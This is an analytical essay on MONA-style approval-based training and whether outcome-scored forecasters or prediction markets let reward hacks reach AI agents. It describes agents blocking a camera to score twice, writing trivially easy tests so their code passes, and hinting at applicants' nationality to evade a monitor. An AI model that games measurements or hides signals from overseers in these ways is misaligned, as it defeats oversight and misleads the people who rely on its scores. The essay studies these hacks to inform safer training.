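# Forecasters and prediction markets as approvers of AI agent actions

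## Approval in place of outcomes: the background

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the result of each action before taking the next. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward usually depends on results. For example, a coding agent receives it when its program passes the tests.

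Results can mislead because a test or sensor records only part of what the designer cares about. One proposed remedy is to teach the agent foresight through an approver's judgement instead of through later results. An approver is a person, panel, market or model that rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. Forecasters seem like natural candidates because their job is to estimate consequences in advance.

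### How later rewards reach earlier actions

Reinforcement learning aims at cumulative reward in the long run, not at immediate reward. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the quantity that the agent should maximise, the return, as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the agent's action at time t, and the discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore have a high return. For example, a quiet opening move in chess brings no reward, but if the game ends in a win, training gives the move a share of the credit. Researchers call this credit assignment.

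Credit assignment is often crude for agents built on language models. Many receive a single reward at the end of a long run. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of the problem, puts typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that GRPO, a common training algorithm, gives every action in a run the same credit, regardless of its contribution. In a failed run, a wrong step at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. Likewise, when a run scores well because an early action corrupted the measurement, that action gets as much credit as the honest work.

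Zhang counts 56 methods that try to assign credit more precisely. They would not solve the problem of actions that corrupt the measurement. Such an action does raise the final reward, so an accurate method would give it more credit.

Behaviour of this kind is a reward hack, meaning that it earns high reward but the designer would reject it if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacks by the number of steps they need. A single-step hack is one undesired action that scores well, such as a chatbot telling a user what they want to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that only work together.

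The simplest example is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that watches the hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent's reward goes up by 1 for each box in the hole and down by 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can use one box to block the camera's view. The episode then continues after the other box goes in, so the agent can score again by pushing in the blocking box.

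Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the hack, which blocks the camera, takes 25 (these step counts are invented). The direct route returns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the hack returns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. The push that blocks the camera immediately earns only −0.01, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credits that push with the later reward it makes possible, so the agent learns to block the camera.

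Farquhar and colleagues regard multi-step hacks as much harder to catch than single-step ones. A series of actions offers more ways to cheat than a single action, and early actions can make the evaluation of later ones unreliable. A long series can also lead the agent into situations no human has encountered, where people have little except the score to judge by.

### Myopic training and the MONA objective

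If γ is 0, every term of the return after the first disappears, and Sutton and Barto call the agent "myopic". Myopic training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward. In the grid, the push that blocks the camera now earns only −0.01, so training no longer teaches the hack. But it doesn't teach the full task either, because a push that brings a box halfway to the hole also earns −0.01. At most, the agent learns to push in a box that is already at the edge.

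MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, puts the missing foresight into the reward itself. In state s the agent should choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is the approval reward, which is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An approver of the box-pushing agent might give 0.5 to a push towards the hole and 0 to a push towards the camera. The approver doesn't have to understand the trick to give the second push a low rating, because pushing a box in front of a camera looks like an odd way to fill a hole. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the preparatory steps of a hack tend to look weird to a human, who then has no reason to rate them highly.

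The idea of training on approval goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when they are not. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that their work draws on Christiano's. The *MONA* paper adds a precise training objective and experiments in which ordinary training produced multi-step hacks and MONA prevented them.

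The approver's rating must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow it to rest on the agent's own explanation, on thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences, or on a prediction market, though they attach a warning to the last option. They rule out step-by-step ratings worked out backwards from the results.

Farquhar and colleagues also state the benefit as a theorem about incentives. In a causal diagram, the agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they end with the state that the action directly produces, the action's immediate reward and its approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a later hack, but it still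 gains by making the present action look better to the approver than it is.

### What MONA leaves alone, and what it costs

That remaining incentive is for single-step hacks, which MONA does not address. In one of the paper's environments, the agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the stored answer. A separate penalty on long programs discouraged this.

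The size of a step therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that they can evaluate accurately. In the interview with Filan, Lindner suggested making a step the longest stretch in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which the designers could not recover. He also said that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is already more or less MONA, because it typically optimises one reply at a time. MONA makes a difference when an agent acts for hours and developers would otherwise score only the final result.

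MONA also does not guarantee good behaviour over many steps. It removes a reason for multi-step hacking that reinforcement learning would have given the agent, but such hacking is still possible. Each step towards a hack might happen to look best to the approver. The agent might also have acquired its own goals in training, and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later.

Training an agent on approval instead of outcomes loses good strategies that the approver cannot foresee. The paper's example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that learns only from what humans expect to work would be unlikely to learn it. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted the example because Lee thought hard about the move when he saw it and commentators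 seemed to half understand it. Filan thought some openings introduced by Go programs were better examples, because people saw their merit only after playing out about ten more moves. Lindner replied that the approver need not be one expert, and that a team that debated the move at length might have approved it.

Two results in the paper's appendix show precisely how the agent's performance depends on the approver. If the approval reward equals the future reward that an expert would collect after the action, the agent collects at least as much reward as the expert. If it equals the future reward that the best possible agent would collect, MONA finds a policy as good as any that ordinary reinforcement learning could find. So MONA sacrifices less performance as the approver's foresight improves. Both results measure performance by the rewards as the designer wrote them, including any errors.

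Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for agents whose hacks people can no longer reliably detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, for which they advised closer monitoring first.

### Why anyone would ask forecasters

A single overseer is a poor judge of the consequences of an expert's actions, let alone those of an agent that knows more than any expert. Suppose an agent proposes to restructure a company's database. One manager may not know whether the change will still seem wise in six months, but someone else may know that a similar migration failed elsewhere, and another person may have read the relevant code. An open call for forecasts, with money at stake, gives such people a reason to share what they know and investigate further.

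Averaging many people's forecasts also helps, but it does not reduce errors they all share. If 25 people each misjudge a probability by about 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent, the error of their average is typically about 4 points.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this as delegation to a more powerful predictor. The overseer still sets the approval reward but takes the estimate from a market or a research team, so the agent can learn any plan that makes sense to that market or team. Even if forecasting would be far too slow for an agent at work, forecasters can do it during training, on actions that the developers have collected beforehand.

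### How forecasters earn their money

Someone who pays for forecasts wants honest ones, but a penalty that seems fair can reward exaggeration. For example, the buyer might count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and fine the forecaster in proportion to the gap between that number and the stated probability. A forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance would then expect a gap of 0.42 after saying 70%, but only 0.30 after saying 100%.

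A proper scoring rule pays forecasters in such a way that they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. For the same forecaster, who believes the chance is 70%, the score works out as follows.

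| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In general, a forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty and does not depend on p. The second term is zero only when p equals q. If an employer paid $100 × (1 − score), the honest forecaster in the table would expect $79 and the one who says 90% would expect $75.

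A prediction market produces a probability through trading. Its basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 62 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 8 cents by buying it, and one who puts the chance at 55% expects to gain 7 cents by selling it. Such orders move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and observers read a price of 62 cents as a probability of about 62%. This reading is approximate because fees, a shortage of traders and the cost of tying up money can all keep the price away from what the participants believe.

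Under either method, forecasters can be paid only after someone decides what happened, which is called resolving the question. A well-drafted question names the source and the rule in advance. For example, it might resolve to "yes" if a given test suite reports no failures on a given date. On a public platform, staff usually consult the source and announce the result, and some markets send disputed cases to a vote or to arbitrators. For questions about an AI agent, the resolver might well be a program that reads a test report or a sensor log. In each case, forecasters' pay depends on the measured outcome, which is what the tests, sensors or judges record. This may differ from the intended outcome, which is what the designer wants to happen. In the grid with the camera, for example, the record would show two boxes' worth of reward.

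A developer who uses a prediction market as the approver opens a market on whether the final tests will pass if the agent takes a certain action. The price is 0.62, and the developer uses that number as the approval reward. The price for a rival action is 0.55, so training favours the first action. Weeks later the tests run, the question resolves and the traders are paid. The agent's reward was fixed before then, without using any test result, so the restriction on approvers appears to hold.

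But these forecasters are scored on outcomes, so they earn more the better their forecasts match what someone later records. The agent never sees the outcome, but the people who approve its actions are paid according to it. Does paying them this way restore the agent's incentive to hack, which myopic training removed?

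## How outcome scoring can pass a reward hack on to the agent

Forecasters who are paid for accuracy gain nothing by asking whether the agent deserves its score. If they foresee that a hack will score well, they forecast a high score, which raises the approval reward, and training reinforces the hack. This pass-through can happen even though nobody uses a real outcome to set the agent's reward.

How much of a reward hack gets through to the agent depends on what the forecasts are about, how accurate they are and how often the forecasters update them. MONA's designers saw this danger, but their statements about prediction markets are not all consistent.

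### What MONA's designers have said about markets

In the January 2025 blog post that introduced MONA, Farquhar and colleagues allowed approval to be based on prediction markets or large-scale forecasting exercises, as long as nobody checked what actually happened. In the paper, they allow the same on the same condition and add tournaments to the list.

A commenter on the post objected that people often can't interpret a market, so using one would miss some of the point of MONA, which is to produce agents whose plans humans can predict. The commenter suggested that no single person might understand the agent's strategy, or that traders might guess correctly that its steps would lead to whatever counted as a good outcome, without knowing how. That would resemble the rewards from the future that MONA removes. The authors agreed that with a market one can no longer claim that individual humans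 understand the strategy. In response to the rest of the objection, they referred to a passage in the paper.

In one of the MONA paper's test environments, an agent reviews invented loan applications in two steps. First it rewrites the application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalises any mention of it. Then it accepts or rejects the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to hint at nationality in ways the monitor didn't catch. In one case it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did not learn to do this, and its score was close to the highest possible without using nationality.

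Suppose the overseer sets the approval reward from a market on the agent's final score. Some traders read the rewritten application and notice that its tone reveals the applicant's nationality. They correctly predict a high score, and their payout depends only on the score, however the agent gets it. The overseer sees the high price, approves the rewriting step and so reinforces a hidden signal without knowing it exists. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when someone delegates a job to people with different interests.

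In the months after the paper appeared, its authors narrowed what should count as approval. They said it should express a human's own view of whether an action is likely to lead to good consequences. If the human instead consulted a highly accurate simulator of the future and rated the outcome it showed, the incentive for multi-step hacks would return. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that if a prediction market or a perfect simulator predicted the future and humans merely evaluated the predicted outcome, there would be "the same leakage of future reward into the current incentives".

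### Where a market stands among ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues give their warning about markets in a list of six ways to construct an approval reward, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| Rank | Construction | Where the rating comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicted outcomes with the overseer's policy | The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
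| 2 | Overseer's prediction of the action's value | The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| 3 | Delegation to a more powerful predictor | A market or research team makes one of the two predictions above | The predictor may foresee a high score and not mention the hack behind it |
| 4 | Simulated outcomes with the overseer's policy | The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
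| 5 | Simulated outcomes with the agent's policy | The agent finishes the task in a simulator | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Recreating reinforcement learning | The agent finishes the task in reality and the approver works backwards from the final reward | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expected an overseer's own prediction of an action's value to be the right choice in many cases. They also found that hacking returned when they had a frozen model finish the task and based the approval on its result. They left others to map the rest of the range in realistic settings, and little work has followed. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took up the ranking as an open problem in the camera gridworld. In brief pilot runs, agents trained on learned models of approval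 did not hack, but the best of them did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

The permission and the warnings are compatible if keeping real outcomes out of the rating is necessary but not sufficient for safe approval. The permission concerns how information reaches the rating, and a market that closes before the consequences appear satisfies it. The warnings concern whose understanding limits the agent. MONA is meant to confine the agent to plans that make sense to the overseer, whereas a market confines it only to plans that some trader expects to work. The blog post is harder to defend, because Farquhar and colleagues also wrote there that designers can guarantee that the rewarded actions are ones a human predicted would be valuable. Designers can't guarantee this if the reward comes from a market price that nobody can fully explain.

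The ranking is also in tension with Lindner's remark, because it places a market above any simulation, while Lindner expected a market to leak as much as a perfect simulator. Both can be right about different markets. Traders who predicted the agent's own later behaviour perfectly would produce the same ratings as a perfect simulator in which the agent finishes the task, which is second from the bottom of the table. Less accurate traders would let fewer hacks through. The result also depends on what the market predicts. A market on how well the overseer would do after the agent's action favours only hacks that the overseer might complete, while a market on how well the agent itself will do can also favour hacks that the overseer would never complete.

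### A coding agent that writes its own tests

In the paper's coding environment, the agent reads a description of a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes a program that should pass them. A language model rates the tests for validity and correctness but is not told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The agent can therefore write tests that are correct but far too easy. In Lindner's example, the task is to count something in a list, and the tests only cover an empty list, for which the right answer is 0, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

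Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write easy tests, but MONA did not. Filan asked why, since easy tests are correct and should earn full marks under MONA too. Lindner answered that the agent didn't write easy tests to begin with, and that myopic training gave it no extra reward for learning to. He also suspected that the rating model had scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher despite its instructions, which would have been enough to favour them because the two kinds were otherwise nearly tied.

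Suppose a developer replaces the rating model with a market on whether the final program will pass the agent's tests. The figures below are invented.

| Tests the agent writes | Chance that the program passes them | Chance that the program is correct | Approval from the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The two kinds of test were nearly tied, but the easy tests now lead by 0.28, even though they reduce the chance of a correct program by 0.40. Keeping the old rating alongside the market wouldn't help much. In the original experiment, the rating had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. At that weight, even a rater who gave thorough tests full marks and easy tests nothing would raise the thorough tests only to 0.80.

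The traders are forecasting correctly, and they would lose money by lowering their forecasts to discourage the easy tests. Suppose a forecaster earns $100 × (1 − Brier score) and believes the easy tests have a 98% chance of passing. An honest forecast has an expected payment of $98.04. If the forecaster instead states 30%, to reflect the real quality of the work, the expected payment falls to $51.80. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts on the question asked, which here is whether the tests will pass. If the question were whether the program is correct, the 30% forecast would have the higher expected payment, provided that someone could resolve the question.

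### From accurate forecasts to ordinary reinforcement learning

The easy tests are one case of a general result. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let v_π(s) be the total measured reward that an agent with policy π will collect on average from state s onwards. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r(s, a) and arrives in state s′, its expected total is

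Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[v_π(s′)]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. Researchers call this function the Q-function or action value.

A developer now asks forecasters how much measured reward the agent will collect after the action if it carries on as it does at present. An accurate forecast is E[v_π(s′)]. The developer uses it as the approval reward r_A, next to the immediate reward r_I, which is simply r(s, a). The quantity that MONA tells the agent to maximise becomes

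r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[v_π(s′)] = Q_π(s, a)

(If the question already covers the immediate reward, the approval alone equals Q and the developer should not add r_I again.)

Myopic training therefore teaches the agent to choose the action with the highest Q in each state. This is one step of policy improvement, and it can't reduce the total measured reward. If the agent makes one choice by the new rule and then returns to its old policy, it can't lose measured reward, because its old choice was among the options. The same holds if it makes two choices by the new rule, or three, and so on to the end of the task. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem to show that MONA can match or beat an expert, and the theorem also applies when the "expert" is the agent as it was before this round of training.

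After the round, the agent has a new policy, so the old forecasts are out of date. If the forecasters update them and the developer trains again, the agent improves again. Repeating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard method for solving reinforcement learning problems exactly. A finite problem has finitely many policies that pick one action per state, and each round yields a better one until no improvement is possible. At that point, every action is the best available, assuming the agent also acts as well as possible later, so the policy is optimal for the measured reward. If a hack earns the highest measured reward, the agent ends up hacking.

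The grid with the camera illustrates the rounds if we treat each stretch of movement as one action. Blocking the camera with a box takes 5 steps, which lowers the reward by 0.05. Pushing a box into the hole from there takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, as does pushing in the second box. The untrained agent pushes in one box and then stops, whether or not the camera is working.

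| Opening action | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Push a box straight into the hole | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Block the camera first | −0.05 + 0.90 = 0.85 | −0.05 + 1.80 = 1.75 |

In round 1, the forecasters rightly expect that an agent that blocks the camera will then push in one box and stop, so blocking scores less than the direct route. But if training also includes the situation where the camera is blocked and one box is already in, the agent learns to push in the second box, which earns 0.90 instead of nothing. In round 2, the forecasters take this habit into account, and blocking the camera scores 1.75. Myopic training has now taught a multi-step hack without ever crediting an action with a later reward. A longer hack may take more rounds, with each round teaching an earlier stage.

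### What the derivation assumes

Real markets won't satisfy every condition of this argument, and each failure has its own effect.

The forecasts must be about the measured return. If they are about something else, they lead the agent towards that instead, so the wording of the question matters a great deal.

The forecasts must also be accurate, but only enough to rank the actions correctly. If no forecast is off by more than ε, an action that beats its rival by more than 2ε will still rank higher. In the example with the tests, the gap is 0.28, so errors of up to 0.13 in either direction would still leave the easy tests ranked higher. Larger errors might hide the hack, but they might also lead the agent to learn useless actions that forecasters overrate. That would be a single-step hack of the approver, which MONA does not protect against.

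The forecasts must assume that this agent will carry on with the task. If the forecasters instead assume that a careful human will take over, a hack that needs the agent's cooperation later loses its value. If they assume that the best possible agent will take over, a single round leads to an optimal policy. Traders might come close to this by accident if they expect the developer to keep training the agent before the question resolves, because they'll then forecast the behaviour of the later, better agent.

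An agent can learn a hack over several rounds only if the forecasters keep updating their forecasts as the agent changes. A forecaster who studies only the original agent gives just one step of improvement. In the grid, training would stop after round 1 and the agent would never learn to block the camera. However, one round can be enough if the agent already performs the later steps of the hack. The coding agent can already write a program that passes easy tests, so the first forecasts favour easy tests.

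The agent learns the hack only if training includes the states and actions that make up the hack and finds the action with the highest score. A high forecast for an action has no effect if the agent never tries it and nobody adds it to the training data. Heath attributed his agents' poor results to insufficient optimisation, so the absence of hacking in those short runs is weak evidence that the approval itself was safe.

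Finally, the proof of convergence assumes a finite problem and a state that contains everything relevant. A language-model agent meets too many situations for a developer to list, and learning from a sample of them can introduce errors that the proof rules out. Policy iteration might then stall or cycle between policies before it reaches the highest-scoring hack. But each update still pushes in the same direction, because the agent receives more reward for an action wherever forecasters correctly expect it to raise the measured score.

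### Why the theorem about incentives still holds

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states and rewards. This result is consistent with everything above.

In their causal diagram, only the immediate reward and the approval count for an action, and the action cannot affect either of them through a later reward.

The diagram stays the same when a developer replaces a human approver with a market. The price depends on what traders can see when they trade, such as the tests the agent has just written. It can't depend on the result of running those tests, because they haven't been run yet. If someone secretly altered the result afterwards, the agent's reward for writing the tests would stay the same, so the theorem holds.

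But the agent still gains from high approval, and when the approvers are accurate forecasters, it can raise their approval without deceiving them. It can choose actions that will lead to a high measured score, and some of those actions are hacks.

A scholarship works the same way if a school awards it in March based on a tutor's prediction of a student's June exam mark. The actual mark comes too late to affect the award. Suppose the student has stolen the exam paper and the tutor knows it. If the school pays the tutor only for accuracy, the tutor will predict a top mark, and the student will get the scholarship because of the theft.

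The theorem does rule out a gain from consequences that the forecasters fail to predict. Over several rounds, though, real outcomes influence the agent's training, because forecasters study how earlier runs turned out before they price the next ones. The theorem doesn't cover this influence, because it applies to a single choice by the agent, and the reward for that choice is fixed before the outcome arrives.

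### Ngo's argument against myopic training

Richard Ngo challenged this approach in his 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as related work. He argues that a supervisor can't train a capable agent by approval without predicting the consequences of its actions. He concludes that ratings based on predicted consequences give the agent much the same incentives as ratings based on real ones, and are harder to produce.

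One part of his case is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be any approval function at all. Then define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The highest return that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s is then exactly M(s, a). An agent that learns from R by ordinary reinforcement learning will therefore prefer the same actions as an agent that learns from M myopically.

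Filan also put a hypothetical case to Lindner in which an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. The imagined continuation contains propaganda in favour of AI. The supervisor may fall for the propaganda, or may see that the book will sell. Either way, the first paragraph gets a high rating, and the agent learns to carry out its plan to write the propaganda. Ngo argues that a supervisor who couldn't imagine the book in enough detail to fall for it couldn't train the agent to build a rocket either, because that requires knowing months ahead which nuts and bolts will be needed.

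Lindner accepted that a policy with long-term hacks could be optimal even under myopic training. He doubted that training would find it, because the odd-looking first step would have to be approved by itself.

The mathematical part proves less than it seems to, at least against a human approver, because it shows that some reward function matches the approval but not that this function is the one the designer wrote. Suppose a human in the grid rates blocking the camera at 0 because it looks odd, and rates the best push afterwards at 0.90. With γ = 1, the matching reward for blocking the camera is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90, whereas the designer's reward penalized it by only 0.05. An agent that learned from the matching reward by ordinary reinforcement learning would leave the camera alone.

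An accurate forecaster scored on outcomes adds no penalty for odd-looking steps. Once policy iteration has converged, M is the optimal Q-function of the measured reward, and the formula returns, on average, the designer's own reward, including its errors. Filan made the same point in the interview, saying that using the Q-function of the actual reward as approval is just normal reinforcement learning. Ngo's equivalence is therefore a strong objection to using a good prediction market as the approver, but a weak one to using a person who marks down odd-looking steps.

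The rocket example also assumes that the supervisor must work out how a plan succeeds, which a trader doesn't need to do. If 49 of the last 50 programs passed when the agent wrote easy tests, the trader can put the next program's chance of passing at about 98% without opening any files. Filan described a similar case, in which an AI sets up another program or a company to pursue some target. An approver may not know how the program or company will hit the target but still be confident that it will. Forecasters can therefore pass a hack on to the agent while understanding much less than Ngo's supervisor would need to.

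Lindner's reply becomes weaker for the same reason. It relies on each step being judged separately, so that any step of the hack might get a low rating. When forecasters supply the ratings, they base every rating on the same predicted final score, so a strange first step gets a high rating once enough traders know that it leads to a high score.

Filan gave Lindner another example, in which an AI makes a chemical that leaves its human rater woozy and generous. Lindner thought that a rater who saw this beforehand in a simulation would be more suspicious than one who gave a rating only after taking the chemical. That seems right for a rater who is free to object, but a trader whose contract pays according to the woozy rater's rating would have to forecast that rating.

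### Hacks that no forecaster foresees

The agent gets no approval for a hack that nobody foresees, so some protection remains. Lindner told Filan that a prediction market might still work if none of its participants thought of the hack, but might fail if some did.

Filan added that the danger lies in what he called a "middle zone of knowledge", where the approver foresees the high score but doesn't realise that the agent will get it in a bad way. An approver who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the action for it, and one who foresees both the score and the trick behind it can refuse. Lindner thought that human approvers would seldom be in this middle zone, but agreed that a prediction market could be.

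Paying for accuracy makes matters worse, because approvers who know everything no longer protect the developer. A trader who understands the whole trick has the same financial reason to forecast a high score as one who knows only that the score will be high. The developer is protected only if traders don't know the score will be high, and markets pay them to find out. Suppose that most traders find the easy tests odd and price them at 0.60. A trader who knows that such tests nearly always pass expects to gain 38 cents on every contract bought at that price and, with enough money, can push the price most of the way to 0.98.

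Traders' ignorance may also be brief. Suppose no trader has thought of blocking the camera, and the agent does it by chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the blocking push with the extra reward from that run. The market gives the push a low rating, so the agent learns nothing about the hack from that run. But when the question resolves, traders can see a score of 1.75 where everyone expected 0.90. Those who compare the runs will price the next blocked camera higher, even if they can't tell why blocking it raises the score.

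The protection lasts longest for hacks that need a long and exact sequence of actions. Farquhar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an agent would find such a sequence without planning for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the sequence piece by piece, because it rewards the earlier actions that led to any partial success. Under a market, the agent gets no reward for the pieces until some forecaster recognises their value. Hacks of this kind may well be the most dangerous, since people are least likely to understand them.

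A developer can't keep this protection and also get the full benefit of using forecasters. Developers hire forecasters because they foresee more than a single overseer, including good plans that the overseer would have missed. If they are forecasting the measured score, they can also foresee hacks that would raise it. The developer still gains some delay over ordinary reinforcement learning. Before the agent learns a hack that depends on later steps, the forecasts for the hack's early steps have to rise, and the developer can ask the forecasters why an odd-looking action suddenly seems so promising.

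## Testing whether hacks get through, and what tests have found

A developer can test whether an approver lets hacks through by building a small task that contains a known hack, training an agent on the approver's ratings, and seeing what the agent learns. The developer can measure the intended outcome separately in such a task, which is often impossible in the agent's later work.

Researchers have used four procedures, and a developer can combine them.

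| Test | What the tester does | Sign that a hack got through |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Scores the agent's work with a measure kept out of training | The training score rises while the held-out score falls or stalls |
| Swapped feature | Changes one feature the agent should ignore and nothing else | The agent's decisions change |
| Hacking start | Begins training with an agent that already hacks | The agent goes on hacking |
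| Uninformed approver | Trains a second agent with an approver that knows nothing of outcomes | Only the agent with the outcome-based approver hacks |

### A score the agent never trains on

Farquhar and colleagues' coding environment had at least ten held-out tests per problem, which the researchers supplied and the agent never saw, in addition to the tests the agent wrote. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that could already solve simple Python problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave it room to improve. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the agent's tests credit for the program's reward.

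The ordinary agent got the higher training score but did worse on the held-out tests, so a developer who had only the training scores would have picked the wrong agent. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

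The researchers think the transcripts may show the hack starting before the training curves clearly did. After 300 to 400 steps, the agents were given a problem that asked for a program to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences.

This kind of comparison is informative only if ordinary training produces the hack. The same team built an auction game in which two agents could have made more money by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tried this, and signalled their price limits through the size of their opening bids. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers therefore couldn't use the game to test whether MONA prevents collusion, and left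 it out of their main results.

### Swapping the feature the agent should ignore

In the loan environment, the researchers could work out the best honest score in advance. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that relies on cash flow, which is right 70% of the time, can expect

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that uses nationality can score as high as 1. Over five runs of each method, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored well above that. Neither agent set off the monitor, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

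Few real tasks have a calculable ceiling, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't need one. They changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer that counted as correct. An agent that relied on nationality alone would fall from 1 to −1, while an agent that ignored it would keep its score. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, and the MONA agent's hardly changed. To use this test, the tester must guess which feature the agent might be misusing.

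The lack of flags from the monitor turned out to mean very little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned a bonus for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't state nationality, but hinted at it through its wording. The researchers suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training.

They also checked whether the hack needed two steps by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen model, one that no longer learns, and letting it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the agent, so the hack depended mostly on how the summary was written. Later the gap widened because the agent had also learned to read its own hints.

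### The hack returns when approval depends on an outcome

Another experiment comes closest to testing an outcome-scored forecaster. In the main loan experiment, the monitor rated each summary, but here Farquhar and colleagues used the result of a trial run instead. A frozen model read the summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

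The agent still trained myopically, so its summaries earned no reward from its own later decisions. But it quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the sentiment of the summary, and the frozen model used that sentiment in its decisions. Swapping the nationalities changed the decisions, which confirmed that the hack had returned. Myopic training had removed the agent's reason to coordinate with its later self, but the agent still had a reason to coordinate with the frozen model.

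Now suppose forecasters earn money by predicting the reward for the frozen model's decision. Accurate forecasters would predict at most 0.4 for a neutral summary and up to 1 for one whose tone reveals the nationality. Their forecasts would equal the average approval from the trial runs, so the agent would have the same reason to add the hint. One round of training would be enough, because the frozen model already responds to tone.

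The experiment doesn't show how accurate real forecasters would be. A panel might overlook the tone, at least until it had seen some results. The task also had only two steps, and the models all came from a single family. But the experiment does show that withholding the agent's own later reward isn't enough when the approval comes from someone else's measured outcome.

### What the gridworld adds

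In the camera grid, Farquhar and colleagues could vary the quality of the approval and the number of steps over which the agent optimised. They first computed a policy that did the job as intended, with one box and a clear camera. They set the approval for each action to the reward this policy would go on to collect, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable approver.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did the task properly. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Noise in the approval made the one-step agent fail more often, and it then needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. A longer horizon was safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

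Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to accomplish anything, but it avoided hacks better than an agent with very noisy approval. A poor approver may therefore be worse for safety than no approver.

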